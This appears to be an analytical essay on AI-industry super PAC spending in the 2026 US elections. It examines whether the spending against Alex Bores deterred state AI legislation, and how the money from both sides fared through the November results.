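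Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative then running for the state Senate, belonged to the same informal group of technology-minded legislators as Bores. Before the vote, she said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that the industry's pressure was "terrifying" and that "we're all pretty nervous", but also that the attention had made members of the group want to help each other. Her account is consistent with legislators taking the threat seriously, but she did not say that she or anyone else had given up a bill.

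State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in mid-June. Leading the Future had named Bores as a target in November 2025 and begun its ads in December, before most legislatures opened their 2026 sessions. If the threat of similar spending had deterred many sponsors, the number of bills should have been lower.

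This is useful evidence against a broad chilling effect, but the total might have grown faster without the threat. It also includes bills on every AI subject, many of which Leading the Future had little reason to fight, and a legislator could have replaced a strict safety bill with a mild one without changing the count. All the bills Gluck counted came before Bores lost. The 2027 sessions will be the first in which legislators across the country decide what to introduce knowing how his race ended.

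That June, a coalition of state lawmakers also signed a letter against the Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress that would override state laws on the development of AI models. In the letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), they complained that the proposal would remove state protections without creating a federal framework to replace them. Signing a joint letter is much safer than being the lead sponsor of a bill, though, because a group that spends $8 million on one opponent cannot punish everyone on a long list of signers.

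The boldest response to Bores's loss came six days later, on June 29, when Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for U.S. Senate in Michigan, published an AI plan far stricter than the RAISE Act. According to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*, he wanted voters or public bodies to choose a majority of the board members at frontier AI companies. He also wanted a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate models before companies deployed them. When the magazine asked whether he feared retaliation from the industry's super PACs, he said, "I'm just not afraid of them." He won the Democratic nomination in August.

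Bores's defeat did not silence El-Sayed, but he was one of the candidates least likely to be intimidated. He was running against big money in politics, and the pro-Israel group AIPAC had already spent more than $2 million to help one of his rivals, so an attack from AI investors would have suited his campaign. A cautious legislator with a safe seat and no national following would be a better test, but reporters rarely cover such a legislator's decision not to introduce a bill.

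### Three other sponsors of AI bills

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, won his primary for the state Senate on the day Bores lost. Earlier in 2026, the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He responded by criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign, Axios reported. After the primary, he promised to keep working on AI in the Senate.

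His victory is good evidence that a Republican can defy the industry and the White House on AI and survive a primary, but weaker evidence about what an attack like the one on Bores would do. Federal reports on independent expenditures do not cover state legislative races, so there is no comparable figure for the AI money spent for or against him. A state Senate district also has far fewer voters than a congressional district, so a candidate can meet a much larger share of them in person.

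Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener were in a situation closer to Bores's because both were running for Congress. Rutinel had written an AI bill in Colorado and faced a Democratic primary a week after Bores's. The Information put the AI super PAC money supporting him at just $1 million, nearly all of which appears to have come from Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back.

Wiener, a California state senator who had reached a competitive general election for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, had sponsored some of the country's most important AI legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first major safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener's second, SB 53, became law, and Governor Hochul copied it when she rewrote the RAISE Act. Wiener would have been an obvious target if Leading the Future had wanted to punish the people most responsible for state AI laws. Public First gave money to support him,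 but in late June The Information found that the two networks were not yet opposing each other in any race except Bores's.

Neither man had faced such an attack, so their results could not show how voters respond to one. Both races do show how selective Leading the Future was. By the end of June, a state legislator could see that three well-known sponsors of AI bills were running for Congress, that the industry's largest network had spent millions against only one of them, and that groups on the other side were willing to help all three. Those facts should reduce the fear that Bores's defeat created, at least for a legislator who looked beyond Manhattan.

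All three men were already known for their work on AI when Bores lost. Dropping the subject would have made them look weak, and their names would still have been on their old bills. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence of what a politician who has never sponsored an AI bill would do, since that politician could avoid the dispute by choosing another topic.

### Where the money went from July to November

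After the primary, Leading the Future had far more money left than its opponents' super PACs. It ended June with $31.5 million after giving Think Big and American Mission $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The three super PACs tied to Public First Action had about $2.1 million between them, although the nonprofit could give them more. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

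The group then spent cautiously. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) put the final figure at about $10 million, mostly for candidates in safe seats. The group had once pledged to spend about that much against Bores alone.

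Sledge, who did the Intercept analysis, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge suggested that the Manhattan primary might have forced the industry "to step away from the limelight". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data center construction and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI.

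The retreat fits Sledge's account, but that does not prove the Manhattan race caused it. Leading the Future has close ties to Fairshake and may have planned all along to use the same strategy, which White calls "back the winners". A super PAC that supports likely winners gains friends in Congress and an impressive record at low cost. In 2026, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also wanted allies in both parties, and heavy spending in the races that decided control of Congress would have angered one of them.

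Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the race, but in November Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Public First described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

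Public First's claim went too far. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress that night. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing the industry, Republicans backed by the groups favouring regulation should have done better. A national swing towards Democrats explains both sets of defeats more simply. Chow attributes that swing partly to anger over data centers, but data centers raise questions about electricity bills, water and land, which are separate from the safety of frontier models, the subject of Bores's law.

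The money spent supporting Bores was the largest losing bet either AI network made in 2026. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent at least $13.2 million supporting him, nearly three times what Leading the Future's super PACs spent on Graham. White's criticism that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers therefore applies to both sides.

The November results also weakened the precedent behind the deterrence argument. Brown's 2024 defeat had made Fairshake feared and suggested to legislators that opposing a rich industry ends a career. In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out. White argues that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, so Brown's return should reduce that power.

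In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's main funders. But the group still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, and spending on a primary with several candidates remains cheaper than spending on a close general election.

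Lasher won the general election on November 3 (Campbell, 2026, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*). He takes office in January 2027, so he has not yet been able to vote on federal AI law. Bores remained involved with the RAISE Act after his defeat, appearing with Hochul in September. In October he told The Intercept that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His second two-year term in the Assembly runs until the end of 2026.

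### Whether candidates will refuse AI money

Politicians could also learn from the Manhattan race that accepting AI money from anyone is dangerous. Bores lost after his rivals spent weeks attacking him over his rich supporters. Lasher, who had no AI super PAC behind him, won and made a point of rejecting both companies. In South Carolina, Andrews had some success linking her opponent to the industry.

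Some groups were trying to make such attacks easier. Common Dreams reported that the progressive organisation Demand Progress had launched AI Money Watch, a website that lists the candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes. During early voting in Manhattan, Dayen described a super PAC supporting Bores that planned to follow Leading the Future into other races "to expose their money and agenda". Green told him the aim was to turn Leading the Future's spending "from an asset to a liability". He compared the plan to the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, in which Elon Musk's spending gave people a reason to vote against the candidate he supported. Green thought Anthropic was badly placed to make that argument because it did not have "clean hands".

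Other Democrats were looking for ways to keep taking the industry's money. The Information reported that Representative Sam Liccardo of California had been directing small amounts from technology donors to fellow Democrats because he thought voters would object less to modest contributions than to a billionaire's millions. His approach would have helped Bores only a little. Bores raised a lot of money from AI workers in donations within the legal limits, and his opponents attacked him for that as well.

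Candidates have limited power to refuse support. Bores could have returned contributions from employees of AI companies, but he could not have stopped Jobs and Democracy PAC from buying ads, only publicly asked it to stay out. Lasher gave up little by promising to ignore both companies, because neither side had been spending to elect him. He did not ask Bloomberg to withdraw his $10 million.

If friendly groups did respect such a request, it would hurt the candidate more than Leading the Future, which can attack without anyone's permission. The candidate would have given up the help needed to survive an attack. Bores's own campaign raised less than half of what Think Big spent against him.
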